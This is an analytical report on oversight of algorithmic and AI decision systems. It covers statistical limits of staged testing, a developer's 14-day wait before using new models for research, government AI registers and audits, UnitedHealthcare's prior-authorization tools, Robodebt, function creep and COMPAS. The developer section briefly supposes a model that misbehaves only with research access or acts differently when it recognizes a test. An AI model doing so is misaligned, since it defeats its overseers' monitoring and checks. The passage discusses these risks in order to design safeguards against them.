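It is less clear how much the results from the first patients can prove. Suppose the AI has the same chance, p, of making a mistake with each patient, independently of the others. The chance of no mistakes in n patients is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make a perfect record less than 5% likely, which gives the limits below.

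| Perfect record over | Error rates it rules out | Chance of a perfect record if the true error rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | Above 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 patients | Above 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,995 patients | Above 0.1% | 5% |

A perfect record over the first 100 patients would not rule out an error rate of 2%. At that rate, the AI would have about a 13% chance of completing the first stage without a mistake. It would then make about eight mistakes with the next 400 patients, who would receive their prescriptions before a physician reviewed them.

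For acne creams, an error rate of 2% might be acceptable, since many mistakes would only mean that a treatment failed. Doctors also make mistakes, and a fair test would measure their error rate on similar patients. Rare but serious errors, such as treating a dangerous skin condition as acne, are more worrying. An algorithm that makes such an error once in 1,000 patients could easily write 500 correct prescriptions in a row.

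The limits also assume that the reviewing physician notices every mistake. If she notices half of them, finding none in 100 patients rules out only error rates above 5.9%. She is also likely to see the AI's proposal before forming her own view, which makes it easier to agree. A better test would be to have a second physician prescribe for the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

The algorithm will be tested much less on some groups of patients than on others. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, only about ten of its members will be among the first 100. Ten correct prescriptions rule out only error rates above 26% for that group. Even if the first 500 patients all received correct prescriptions, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 5.8%.

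Another gap is that the stages depend on the number of patients rather than on time, although acne treatments often take two or three months to work. At 50 patients a week, the service would reach its 500th patient in ten weeks, before anyone knows how most of them have fared. The reviews can show whether a prescription looks reasonable, but finding out whether it helped or caused a reaction requires follow-up.

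The weekly sample protects patients mainly against common errors. Suppose the AI later treats 200 patients a week, the physician checks ten, and a software update starts producing four bad prescriptions a week. There is an 81% chance that a week's sample contains none of them. The physician would need 15 weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then 60 patients would have received a bad prescription. The physician could find the fault much sooner by checking every prescription for a few weeks after each update, which amounts to the re-approval that bank regulators wanted after a material change.

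### A developer's 14-day wait

Some AI developers face a similar decision about their own products, because a new model can do part of the research that will make later models more capable. Using it for this research delegates some of the developer's most sensitive work to a system it has only just built. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research.

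With a fixed two-week wait, everyone can check whether the company kept to it, and a team in a hurry cannot argue that its own model is an obvious exception. But it matters more what the company learns during those two weeks and whether it would act on a bad result, because waiting alone is not evidence that a model is safe to use.

The wait could reasonably end once testers had finished a set of checks that the developer chose before training ended, and the model had worked on other closely watched tasks without serious misconduct. If it completed 3,000 such tasks without an incident, the calculation used for Utah would rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. At that rate, there could still be 1,000 incidents if researchers then gave the model a million tasks. The developer would therefore need to keep monitoring the model after the wait, especially for misconduct that it might commit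 only when it had access to research systems.

Extending the wait would make sense if the checks were unfinished on the fourteenth day, if testers found an incident they could not explain, or if the model behaved differently when it appeared to recognize a test. Restarting it would also make sense after substantial retraining, because the earlier results would come from a different model.

The company has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to extend the wait, since each extra day delays its own research. The 2011 bank guidance dealt with that kind of conflict by giving validation to people with no stake in the result. A developer could do the same by letting a separate team or an outside body extend the wait without permission from the research managers. If at least one wait lasted longer than 14 days, that would suggest the experiment was working, although it could also mean that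 a model had been unusually troublesome.

### What Canada's register shows

Public registers give outsiders one way to check what departments do in practice, which written rules do not show. In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal organizations.

The register alone does not show whether the missing organizations have no AI or have AI they did not report. It also includes systems that do not make decisions. About 86% of the systems are for the government's own employees, and many of them translate, summarize or search documents. At the time of the study, 39% of the systems were in production and 44% were still in development.

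Software for employees can still affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool ranks possible matches to help identify high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes almost no detail on how officers review its flags. The agency has delegated more if a flag automatically sends a traveller for questioning than if officers treat it as one hint among several.

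Das and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the register. Entries describe what a system can do and the time it is expected to save, but seldom how staff learn to use it or what they should do when its output is uncertain. About a quarter do not specify the system's data. The researchers studied the entries and did not visit the departments, so the training and checks may exist even where entries omit them, but a citizen cannot use the register to find out.

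Das and colleagues noticed few completed impact assessments in the register, and they cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other cases, because the directive covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions, and many of the tools may do neither. But unless a department publishes an assessment or a reason for not doing one, outsiders cannot tell whether the tool was exempt or the department neglected to assess it.

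The register's contents also depend on what departments regard as AI. It has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. Das and colleagues cannot say whether the department left it out or listed it under another name. The department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool without AI, which would explain an omission. Even if that is accurate, an applicant could have good reason to ask how the tool affects which files an officer reads closely and which the officer refuses in bulk.

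### What Dutch auditors found

An auditor can demand documents that a register leaves out. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government, tested nine algorithms against a set of basic requirements and found that only three met all of them (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The Crime Anticipation System, whose predictions the police intelligence officers had abandoned, was one of the six that failed.

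Two years later the Court looked at many more systems in less depth. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), it asked 70 organizations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. More than half of those in use had no risk assessment, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the country's public register. Registration was not yet compulsory, so most of the omissions were legal.

The Dutch figures are stronger evidence than the Canadian ones of whether officials carried out assessments, because the Court asked about unpublished assessments. But in the larger exercise the Court relied on what organizations reported, and they could not report systems they did not know about. A missing assessment also does not show that a system is harmful. Staff may have discussed the risks in meetings without recording them, though the next manager would then have no way of knowing what her predecessors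 had agreed to.

The two audits also find different problems. Counting assessments is a quick way to find missing paperwork, while testing nine algorithms can show that a system with complete paperwork does not work properly. Testing is slower, so auditors can test only a few systems and might do best to choose them at random from the full list. Departments would then have a reason to prepare every system for inspection.

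### Whether controls change anything

Sceptics such as Hood and Rothstein warn that such controls can become mere paperwork, and the gaps in Canada and the Netherlands suggest that many officials do not complete the required documents. The American rules are a further test, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using it.

FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the federal government, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the requirements. Some had met them, others had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied, some still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

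The reclassifications could support either side. An agency might have looked closely at a system for the first time and found that it only sorted internal mail, or it might have described the system more modestly to avoid testing it. An outsider would need to know whether the system's use had changed along with its label to tell which had happened. The rule worked if the agency removed a tool from benefit decisions and then dropped the label, but not if it changed only the description.

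The evidence is stronger that controls can stop projects when someone has the power to refuse them. An American IT director was able to turn down a secretive vendor because her city's review was binding, unlike the advisory reviews elsewhere. In Amsterdam, Smart Check passed three design reviews, and an official stopped it only because it performed poorly on live applications.

This suggests that the paperwork matters less than whether the review includes results from real use and whether the reviewer can refuse approval. Neither guarantees a good decision. Reviewers can block useful software, and delay harms people who would have received faster or more accurate decisions.

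Published failures may also make controls look weaker than they are. If a department drops a proposal because it would never pass review, auditors will find no register entry or failed test. Officials may improve a system while filling in a questionnaire, before anyone outside the team sees it. However, accounts of successful refusals come from people who are proud of them, and nobody has counted how many similar systems the same reviewers approved.

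In 2011, the OCC suggested judging validators' influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank changed a model, or its use, because of their work. A government could apply the same test by keeping the first and last versions of each proposal and recording what the review changed. Australia, which reformed its rules after the Robodebt welfare-debt scandal, could do this as easily as Canada.

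Canada's scoring system would allow a simpler check. If departments choose their answers to avoid needing a deputy head's approval, unusually many systems should score just below 51%, where level III begins, and unusually few just above it. Researchers could start by reading the assessments clustered below the threshold, though a cluster would not prove dishonesty, because a department might have added real safeguards to lower its score. Only about 12 of 303 tools have public assessments, which is too few to look for such a cluster.

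## Internal documents from two inquiries

Registers and audits show which documents an organization completed, but they rarely show what people said when they approved a system. That is usually recorded in minutes, emails and legal advice, which an official inquiry can demand. Inquiries into American health insurers and an Australian welfare scheme released enough of this material for outsiders to follow an approval from one meeting to the next.

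### Three systems at UnitedHealth

Many American health plans require prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree to pay before a patient receives certain kinds of care. In May 2023 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking how the three largest sellers of private Medicare plans, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, handled these requests. The companies handed over more than 280,000 pages. Staff for the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, published their findings in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

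The report concentrates on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving the hospital, often in a skilled nursing facility. Insurers have a strong financial interest in where these patients go. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost the traditional Medicare program about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

Three pieces of software appear in the documents and are easy to confuse.

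| System | What it does | How UnitedHealth came to have it |
|---|---|---|
| HCE Auto Authorization Model | Approves some requests automatically and holds the rest for staff | A UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved it in May 2021 |
| Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization (MAP) | Points the nurse or doctor reviewing a request to relevant evidence | The same committee approved it on 16 April 2021 |
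| nH Predict | Predicts what care a patient will need, and for how long, from similar patients | NaviHealth already used it when UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in May 2020 |

#### What the committee heard

UnitedHealthcare's Utilization Management Program Committee approved the first two systems and also decided which services needed prior authorization. It first met in February 2021, and in March it saw a presentation on the auto-authorization model, which was named after the company's Healthcare Economics department. The model weighed how often the company already denied a service, how prone the service was to fraud and waste, and how much the company would save by approving a request automatically instead of paying someone to review it.

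These factors help a company decide which requests are worth a reviewer's time, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular patient needs care. Using past denials is also risky, because a high denial rate probably made the model hold a request for staff. A service that reviewers had wrongly denied would then keep going back to them.

On 16 April the committee considered MAP. According to the minutes, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case", and tests had shown that it cut six to ten minutes from each review. Members asked whether it might introduce bias, heard that the nurse or doctor was responsible for checking the evidence, and approved the tool.

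That reply named a responsible person but did not answer the question. If MAP found evidence against a request more reliably than evidence for it, a nurse could confirm that every item it showed her was accurate and still base her decision on a one-sided file.

At the same meeting, members asked whether the auto-authorization model was already running at Optum, which sells technology services to many insurers. It was not, but initial tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", or more denials. The minutes describe the increase as "validated" because the new reviews had found evidence for denial that the original reviews had missed.

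When the committee returned to the model in May, members were concerned about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran the private Medicare plans. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether staff should review some of the requests it decided automatically. If the model could only approve requests, as the company maintains, these reviews would have added to costs and exposed more patients to a possible denial. In the passages the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes, nobody asks how many of the additional denials were correct.

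#### What the validation could show

A rising denial rate can be harmless. If staff review 1,000 requests and deny 100, their denial rate is 10%. If a model first approves 500 of the easy requests, staff review only the other 500. They might still deny the same 100 requests, which would double their denial rate to 20% without changing any patient's outcome. The committee needed to know whether the higher rate was a share of all requests or only of those that staff reviewed.

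The explanation in the minutes refers to evidence that the first reviewers had missed, which suggests that the change did affect patients. Some requests that had originally passed must have failed in the test.

Suppose the original reviewers denied 100 of 1,000 requests and the test produced 130 denials. Someone checks the 30 new ones and finds overlooked evidence against each. Those 30 patients might still qualify for care if the rest of their records supported the request, even though the first reviewers were evidently careless. The check would also miss any errors among the original 100 denials. In a 2022 study that the subcommittee cites, federal inspectors found that 13% of the denied requests they sampled met Medicare's rules. At that rate, 13 of the original 100 denials would have been wrong.

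In a fairer test, independent clinicians would have reviewed a random mix of approvals and denials without knowing the earlier decisions. They could have found both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. The minutes do not identify who did the validation, so it is unclear whether that person had a stake in the savings.

CVS calculated the cost of errors more explicitly. In 2019 it tested a model that could automatically approve admissions to hospitals and other facilities. The setting that maximized savings mistakenly approved 1.5% of requests, compared with 2.1% for the setting that maximized approvals. Across nearly half a million requests for members of its private Medicare plans, the difference added more than $8 million to the cost of care and turned a net saving of about $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000.

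A "mistake" in this test was an approval that CVS staff thought should have been a denial. Like the radiologists' opinions in the hospital's tests, the staff's judgements could be wrong, and CVS also had a financial reason to prefer strict ones. CVS began using the model in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities. It told Becker's Hospital Review that many of the documents in the Senate report were outdated or were drafts that did not reflect final decisions.

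#### Why the timing does not settle the cause

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Clinicians still issued the denials, and those using the new software did so more often. The subcommittee's report presents the rise alongside the committee's approvals, which can suggest that the software was to blame, but a footnote acknowledges that the minutes do not show the model issuing denials in place of clinicians.

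There are other reasons for doubt. The published minutes record a tentative approval, but they do not establish when the model went into use. The model also sorted requests for medical procedures generally. If it had made reviewers stricter on all of them, the company's overall denial rate should have risen too, but that rate rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

The arrival of naviHealth fits the pattern better. In March 2021 a separate group at UnitedHealthcare, the Vendor Change Project, announced that the private Medicare division would move its post-acute care to naviHealth. The company denied 1.4% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing those requests. The pandemic is a weak explanation for the increase, since the rate was low before it began and regulators kept some admission rules relaxed until May 2023.

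Even so, naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with nH Predict, and any of these could have contributed to a rise in denials. To isolate the effect of the predictions, an investigator would need to compare patients whose reviewers saw one with similar patients whose reviewers did not.

A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson said that the report "mischaracterizes" the company's clinical practices and ignores Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care, according to *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* in Becker's Hospital Review. All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every denial.

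That may be accurate but omit some of the software's influence, as with NaviHealth's targets for case managers. An internal presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while a patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. Optum describes the tool as a guide for telling families and providers about a patient's likely needs, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

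A lawsuit may produce better evidence about nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used it to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to an order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). In March 2026 the judge wholly or partly granted their requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues). The suit concerns nH Predict, so a verdict would not settle whether the committee was right to approve the other two systems.

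#### Predicting who will appeal

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss another use of machine learning at naviHealth. The company was losing many appeals over post-acute care, and the group wanted to identify likely appeals and act on those cases earlier. The group's stated aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process", partly by collecting better medical information at the start.

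A model like this could help patients if the company used it to catch mistakes, but it would predict who will appeal rather than who has been wrongly denied. A confused patient with no family nearby might have a strong case and a very low predicted chance of appealing. If reviewers took extra care only with likely appellants, the company could reduce its losses on appeal while leaving that patient's denial in place. The emails show that employees explored the idea, but they don't show that anyone built such a model.

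#### What federal inspectors found later

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the US health department published two studies of 19 insurers, based on requests from June 2024. The office's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the insurers and their contractors had denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of those. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%.

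Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those (97% for naviHealth's denials). At the average rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, and nobody would review the other 98 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95% rate may not apply to those 98. But even at the 13% error rate that inspectors found in the earlier study, about 13 of them would have qualified.

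A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, points out that some denials result from missing documents, so an insurer may change its decision because it has better information. Either way, a patient waiting in a hospital bed loses time. Healthcare Dive reports that the inspectors said their data could not show which denials were inappropriate.

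The companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, looked at long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities. NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% of requests for rehabilitation facilities, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Snowbeck (2026) reports in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that UnitedHealth did not comment on the studies when they came out.

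In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) used the inspectors' figures to argue that the problem had persisted or grown worse. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, compared with 12.6% in 2022. It is safer to conclude that the problem persisted, because a difference of 0.3 percentage points between one month and a whole year could easily be chance. The company's reversal of 99.7% of these denials that patients appealed is stronger evidence.

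The inspectors compared companies and contractors, so their figures cannot show what any of the three systems did. They do raise the question, which the committee could have asked in 2021, of how often the company reversed the additional denials on appeal. UnitedHealth's most recent review of its medical policies would not have answered it either. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review found minor problems with how the company develops its policies but did not evaluate how staff apply them.

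The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) is still trying to establish how much UnitedHealthcare delegates. It asked in a 2025 letter whether the company still prohibited AI from making final denials, and it asked again in the July 2026 letter.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people whom software had identified as underreporting their income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces how the scheme was approved and sets out what a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in 2023. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

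| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Social Services obtains legal advice that calculating benefits from averaged income may not be consistent with the law |
| 12 February 2015 | Human Services asks the social services minister, Scott Morrison, for authority to develop the scheme |
| 20 February 2015 | Morrison authorizes further development, in consultation with Social Services |
| 25 March 2015 | The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approves the scheme as a budget measure |
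| Later in 2015 | The scheme starts as a pilot, which the department then expands |
| January 2017 | Human Services pauses the scheme after public criticism |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme consistent with the law, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advises that aspects of the averaging are unlawful, and the scheme soon ends |

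#### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office supplied only the person's annual income, so the software divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain the difference. It demanded repayment from anyone who could not disprove the difference.

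Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and had no job for the other 13. She reported everything correctly and claimed benefits only while she was out of work.

| | Each fortnight with work | Each fortnight without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and reported income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparently unreported income | None | $1,000 |

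The software would wrongly calculate that she had $13,000 of unreported income. Suppose the benefit was $500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. She had no income, so she was entitled to the full $500. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her entitlement to $50, so the department would claim back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 of the $6,500 she had correctly received.

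The same calculation would be exactly right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs could have made the method look accurate. But many people on benefits have irregular incomes, and the Royal Commission identified the failure to account for this as the scheme's basic flaw.

The department delegated the calculation to software that produced a debt unless the person receiving the demand intervened. To do so, she might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. The department planned 866,857 of these checks and expected to save about A$1 billion.

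#### How the warning disappeared

According to the Royal Commission, the request that Morrison received in February 2015 acknowledged that using averages in this way was inconsistent with existing policy, would require a change in the law and was likely to get people's fortnightly income wrong. Morrison gave permission to develop the idea further but had not yet approved its use, so there was still time to change the law or drop the averaging.

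In March, Morrison submitted a proposal called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments" to the Cabinet committee. The proposal did not mention the averaging or the legal obstacle, though the Royal Commission found that officials still intended to use averages. The committee was considering 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio alone, so its members had little opportunity to discover the averaging themselves.

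Averaging was part of the plan from the beginning, so calling it drift would be misleading. But the committee had not been told about it, which makes it hard to say that averaging was within the scheme's mandate. The department could point to a valid Cabinet approval, but the committee's members could fairly say that they had never agreed to the feature that caused the harm.

#### Why the checks after approval failed

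The pilot was a chance to find the error before the department expanded the scheme. Staff could have taken a sample of the supposed debts, obtained payslips from employers and recalculated the debts fortnight by fortnight. In a less careful pilot, they might have measured how much money the scheme was likely to recover, and so counted the woman's false debt as a success.

By the end of 2016, critics were questioning the accuracy and legality of the averages. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it treated recipients, and the Ombudsman began an investigation. The investigation should have been a strong check, since the Ombudsman was independent and asked for the legal advice.

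Social Services supplied a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. It also found that the department had falsely claimed that the 2014 advice applied to a different proposal, and had withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was false. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued for more than two years with an endorsement that appeared independent but rested on misleading information.

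After the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019, the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It cancelled the demands based wholly or partly on averages and promised to repay the money it had collected through them.

#### Two inquiries with different questions

The Royal Commission examined the whole scheme. In July 2023 it referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which initially decided not to act. The official who oversees that commission then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new decision-maker reconsidered the referrals, and a full investigation began in April 2025. The six and 33 other witnesses gave evidence in private.

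The investigation examined only whether the six people's conduct in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 was corrupt under the law. Its report, published in March 2026, found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct.

| Person | Royal Commission (2023) | Anti-corruption commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal left out the averaging and legal problem, and did nothing to correct it | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal |
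| Serena Wilson, an official at Social Services | Knowingly acted in a way that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Scott Morrison | Knew of the legal warning and took no step to ensure that the departments prepared the necessary changes | No corrupt conduct |
| Three other officials | Made findings about misleading Cabinet or the Ombudsman, or failing to give proper legal advice | No corrupt conduct |

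Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging tax data as an established practice at Human Services when a recipient did not respond and there was no other evidence. On that account, he was approving a faster version of an existing practice. The Royal Commission rejected his evidence as untrue. Morrison told Parliament in July 2023 that he rejected the findings against him.

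The 2026 finding does not show that he handled the proposal well, because a minister can fail to follow up a warning without acting corruptly. For the same reason, the 2023 criticism does not show that he was corrupt.

New evidence may also have mattered in some cases. The Royal Commission found that the head of Human Services had told the consulting firm PwC not to deliver a report on the scheme, so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained one, though the instruction could still have been given orally.

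The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use key admissions that witnesses had made during the investigation. Compelling witnesses to answer can therefore help an inquiry learn how an approval happened, but it can also make it harder to punish anyone for it.

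#### New rules for Cabinet proposals

The Royal Commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law, and that departments attach the relevant legal advice. It also recommended changes to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and the Ombudsman, so the anti-corruption commission added none of its own.

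If these rules had been in place in 2015, an official who wanted to hide the legal problem would have had to make a false statement rather than leave something out. That is riskier, and more people would have had a chance to notice. The rules would do less to prevent a scheme that was lawful but inaccurate. To catch that, a committee would need to see the calculation applied to a few realistic cases, including someone who worked for only half the year.

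### Two ways for an approval to fail

UnitedHealthcare's committee heard that denials had risen in testing, accepted an explanation that made the rise look like an improvement, and went ahead a month later. A rule requiring staff to disclose test results would not have changed the decision, because the committee already knew about the rise. It needed someone who would ask for evidence against the explanation and who did not benefit from lower spending on care.

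The Australian Cabinet committee could not weigh a legal warning that was no longer in the proposal. Stricter validation standards might not have helped, because people who leave out the central calculation can also leave out a bad test result. A better protection would have been to let the lawyers or policy officials who had objected report to the committee without going through the officials who wanted the scheme.

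The committees also differ in their responsibility for what followed. UnitedHealthcare's committee could have refused or delayed the model on the evidence it had. The Cabinet committee could have asked how the software would calculate a person's income for each fortnight, but it had less reason to suspect that the method mattered.

### How inquiries select for scandal

Politicians rarely order inquiries into systems that work, so these two cases can show how approvals fail but not how often they do. The Senate investigation followed reports that insurers were using algorithms to limit care, and Australia held its Royal Commission after the government had abandoned Robodebt.

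Inquiry documents can also make warning signs look more predictive than they were. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approvals of algorithmic systems, the minutes of 200 contain a warning, such as an unexplained rise in denials. Ten of these 200 approvals lead to scandal and 190 do not. Ten of the other 800 also lead to scandal. Investigators who studied only the 20 scandals would find an ignored warning in half of them and might conclude that ignoring a warning usually leads to disaster.

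The warnings in this example are still useful, because approvals with a warning end in scandal 5% of the time, four times as often as those without. A committee would be right to investigate each warning, even though it would usually find nothing terrible. A reader who knows the outcome is likely to expect the committee to have foreseen more than the warnings allowed.

Investigators also choose which documents to publish. The Senate staff had 280,000 pages and selected the passages that supported or explained their findings. A hurried email can look like company policy when it appears in a report. Humana called the report partisan. The documents can also favour a company, because managers seldom record informal pressure on their staff in the minutes.

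A less selective inquiry could ask a company for every system its committee considered in a given year, including those it refused, and check a random sample against what happened to patients. UnitedHealthcare's committee voted on two systems in two months in 2021, so a few years of minutes from several insurers might be enough to show whether a warning usually led to refusal, further testing or approval.

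## How delegation grows or shrinks after approval

Minutes and emails can show what a committee knew when it approved a system, but the system may have a very different role five years later. Staff might use it for new purposes, check its output less or abandon it. Researchers can follow these changes if they have evidence from more than one date, such as successive manuals or usage logs.

### What counts as function creep

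"Function creep" commonly means the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, notes that hundreds of publications a year use the term as a criticism, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is meant to do. The system begins to do a different kind of thing, but people treat it as more of the same. For Koops, function creep differs from innovation because people fail to acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

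If the claims office runs twice as many knee patients through its software, it is still using the software for the same purpose. Suppose it then uses the predictions to compare nursing homes, and a year later stops sending patients to homes where they stay longer than predicted. The office is now using the software to decide which nursing homes get its business, and nobody has tested it for that. Each step looks small because it uses figures the office already had.

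Drift overlaps with function creep, but either can occur without the other. If the head of claims announces that the software will also cover stroke patients and never asks the committee, that is drift, even though everyone noticed the change. If the committee approves a major change believing it is a minor upgrade, that could be function creep but not drift.

People who call a change "creep" may be condemning it before anyone has examined it. Koops agrees that the word is pejorative but thinks it is useful because it alerts people to a change in kind and calls for a debate, which could end in favour of the change.

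Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, finds the usual idea of function creep misleading because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, which makes new uses normal. A company can use its gate-control system to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests define what counts as a system's proper purpose. Robodebt supports this argument because the averaging that caused the harm was part of the plan from the start, even though the department expanded the scheme from a pilot.

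Kornweitz even counts some creep as useful. One example is a study by Obermeyer and his colleagues, which showed that an algorithm for scoring patients' health risks gave black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Calling this study creep stretches the term, since the researchers were not making decisions about patients, but an unplanned use can clearly be good.

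An approver needs to know which changes to a system require a decision. A written mandate is more useful for this than the observation that all systems change, because staff can compare the system's current role with what the approver agreed to, without having to settle what the system is for.

A mandate may also need to rule out uses that nobody has adopted. According to Kornweitz, when the United Nations World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that people would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies, and that the Assad government would retaliate. The programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but the workers had reason to be afraid whether or not this was true.

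### Four kinds of change

A system's role can grow in at least four ways after approval, and each leaves different evidence. The examples are from the claims office.

| Change | Example | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New use | Staff use the predictions to choose nursing homes | A log of which departments open the predictions, and why |
| New group of people | The software covers stroke patients as well as knee patients | Patients' diagnoses, month by month |
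| Less human review | Nurses stop reading files before denials | The times at which nurses opened each file and signed each denial |
| Altered software or threshold | An update shortens the typical prediction by a day | Results from running the same old cases through both versions |

An approver who asks only for an annual accuracy figure could miss all four changes, because the software's overall accuracy might stay the same throughout. The changes can also happen together. In Wisconsin, for example, judges began using an offender-management tool in sentencing before anyone had validated it on the state's population.

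### A risk score moves into sentencing

COMPAS is software that uses offenders' criminal records and an interview to score their risk of committing another crime from one to ten. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), only probation and parole departments used such tools at first, to plan supervision and treatment, but courts later began using them in sentencing.

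Northpointe (2011), the company that made COMPAS, wrote in a field guide that agencies used COMPAS for decisions about the "placement, supervision and case management of offenders". In 2012 Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as the statewide tool for its own officers. By then it already had a role in some courts. The 2012 *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, mentions court decisions about pretrial release and sanctions as well as probation.

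The vendor, Northpointe, then promoted the new use itself in *Connecting the Dots* (2015), a white paper for courts and corrections agencies on "supporting evidence-based sentencing decisions". The Michigan Department of Corrections (2017) announced in a manual that it had begun to incorporate COMPAS results, and cited research on evidence-based sentencing.

This expansion was public. A national conference of chief justices had called for research-based sentencing in 2007, and several states had passed laws requiring that judges receive risk assessments. The change in the score's purpose was easier to overlook. A probation officer uses a high score to decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. A judge must also punish and deter, and may treat the score as a reason for prison, so an error that once led to some extra appointments could now lead to years in prison.

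#### What the court allowed

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

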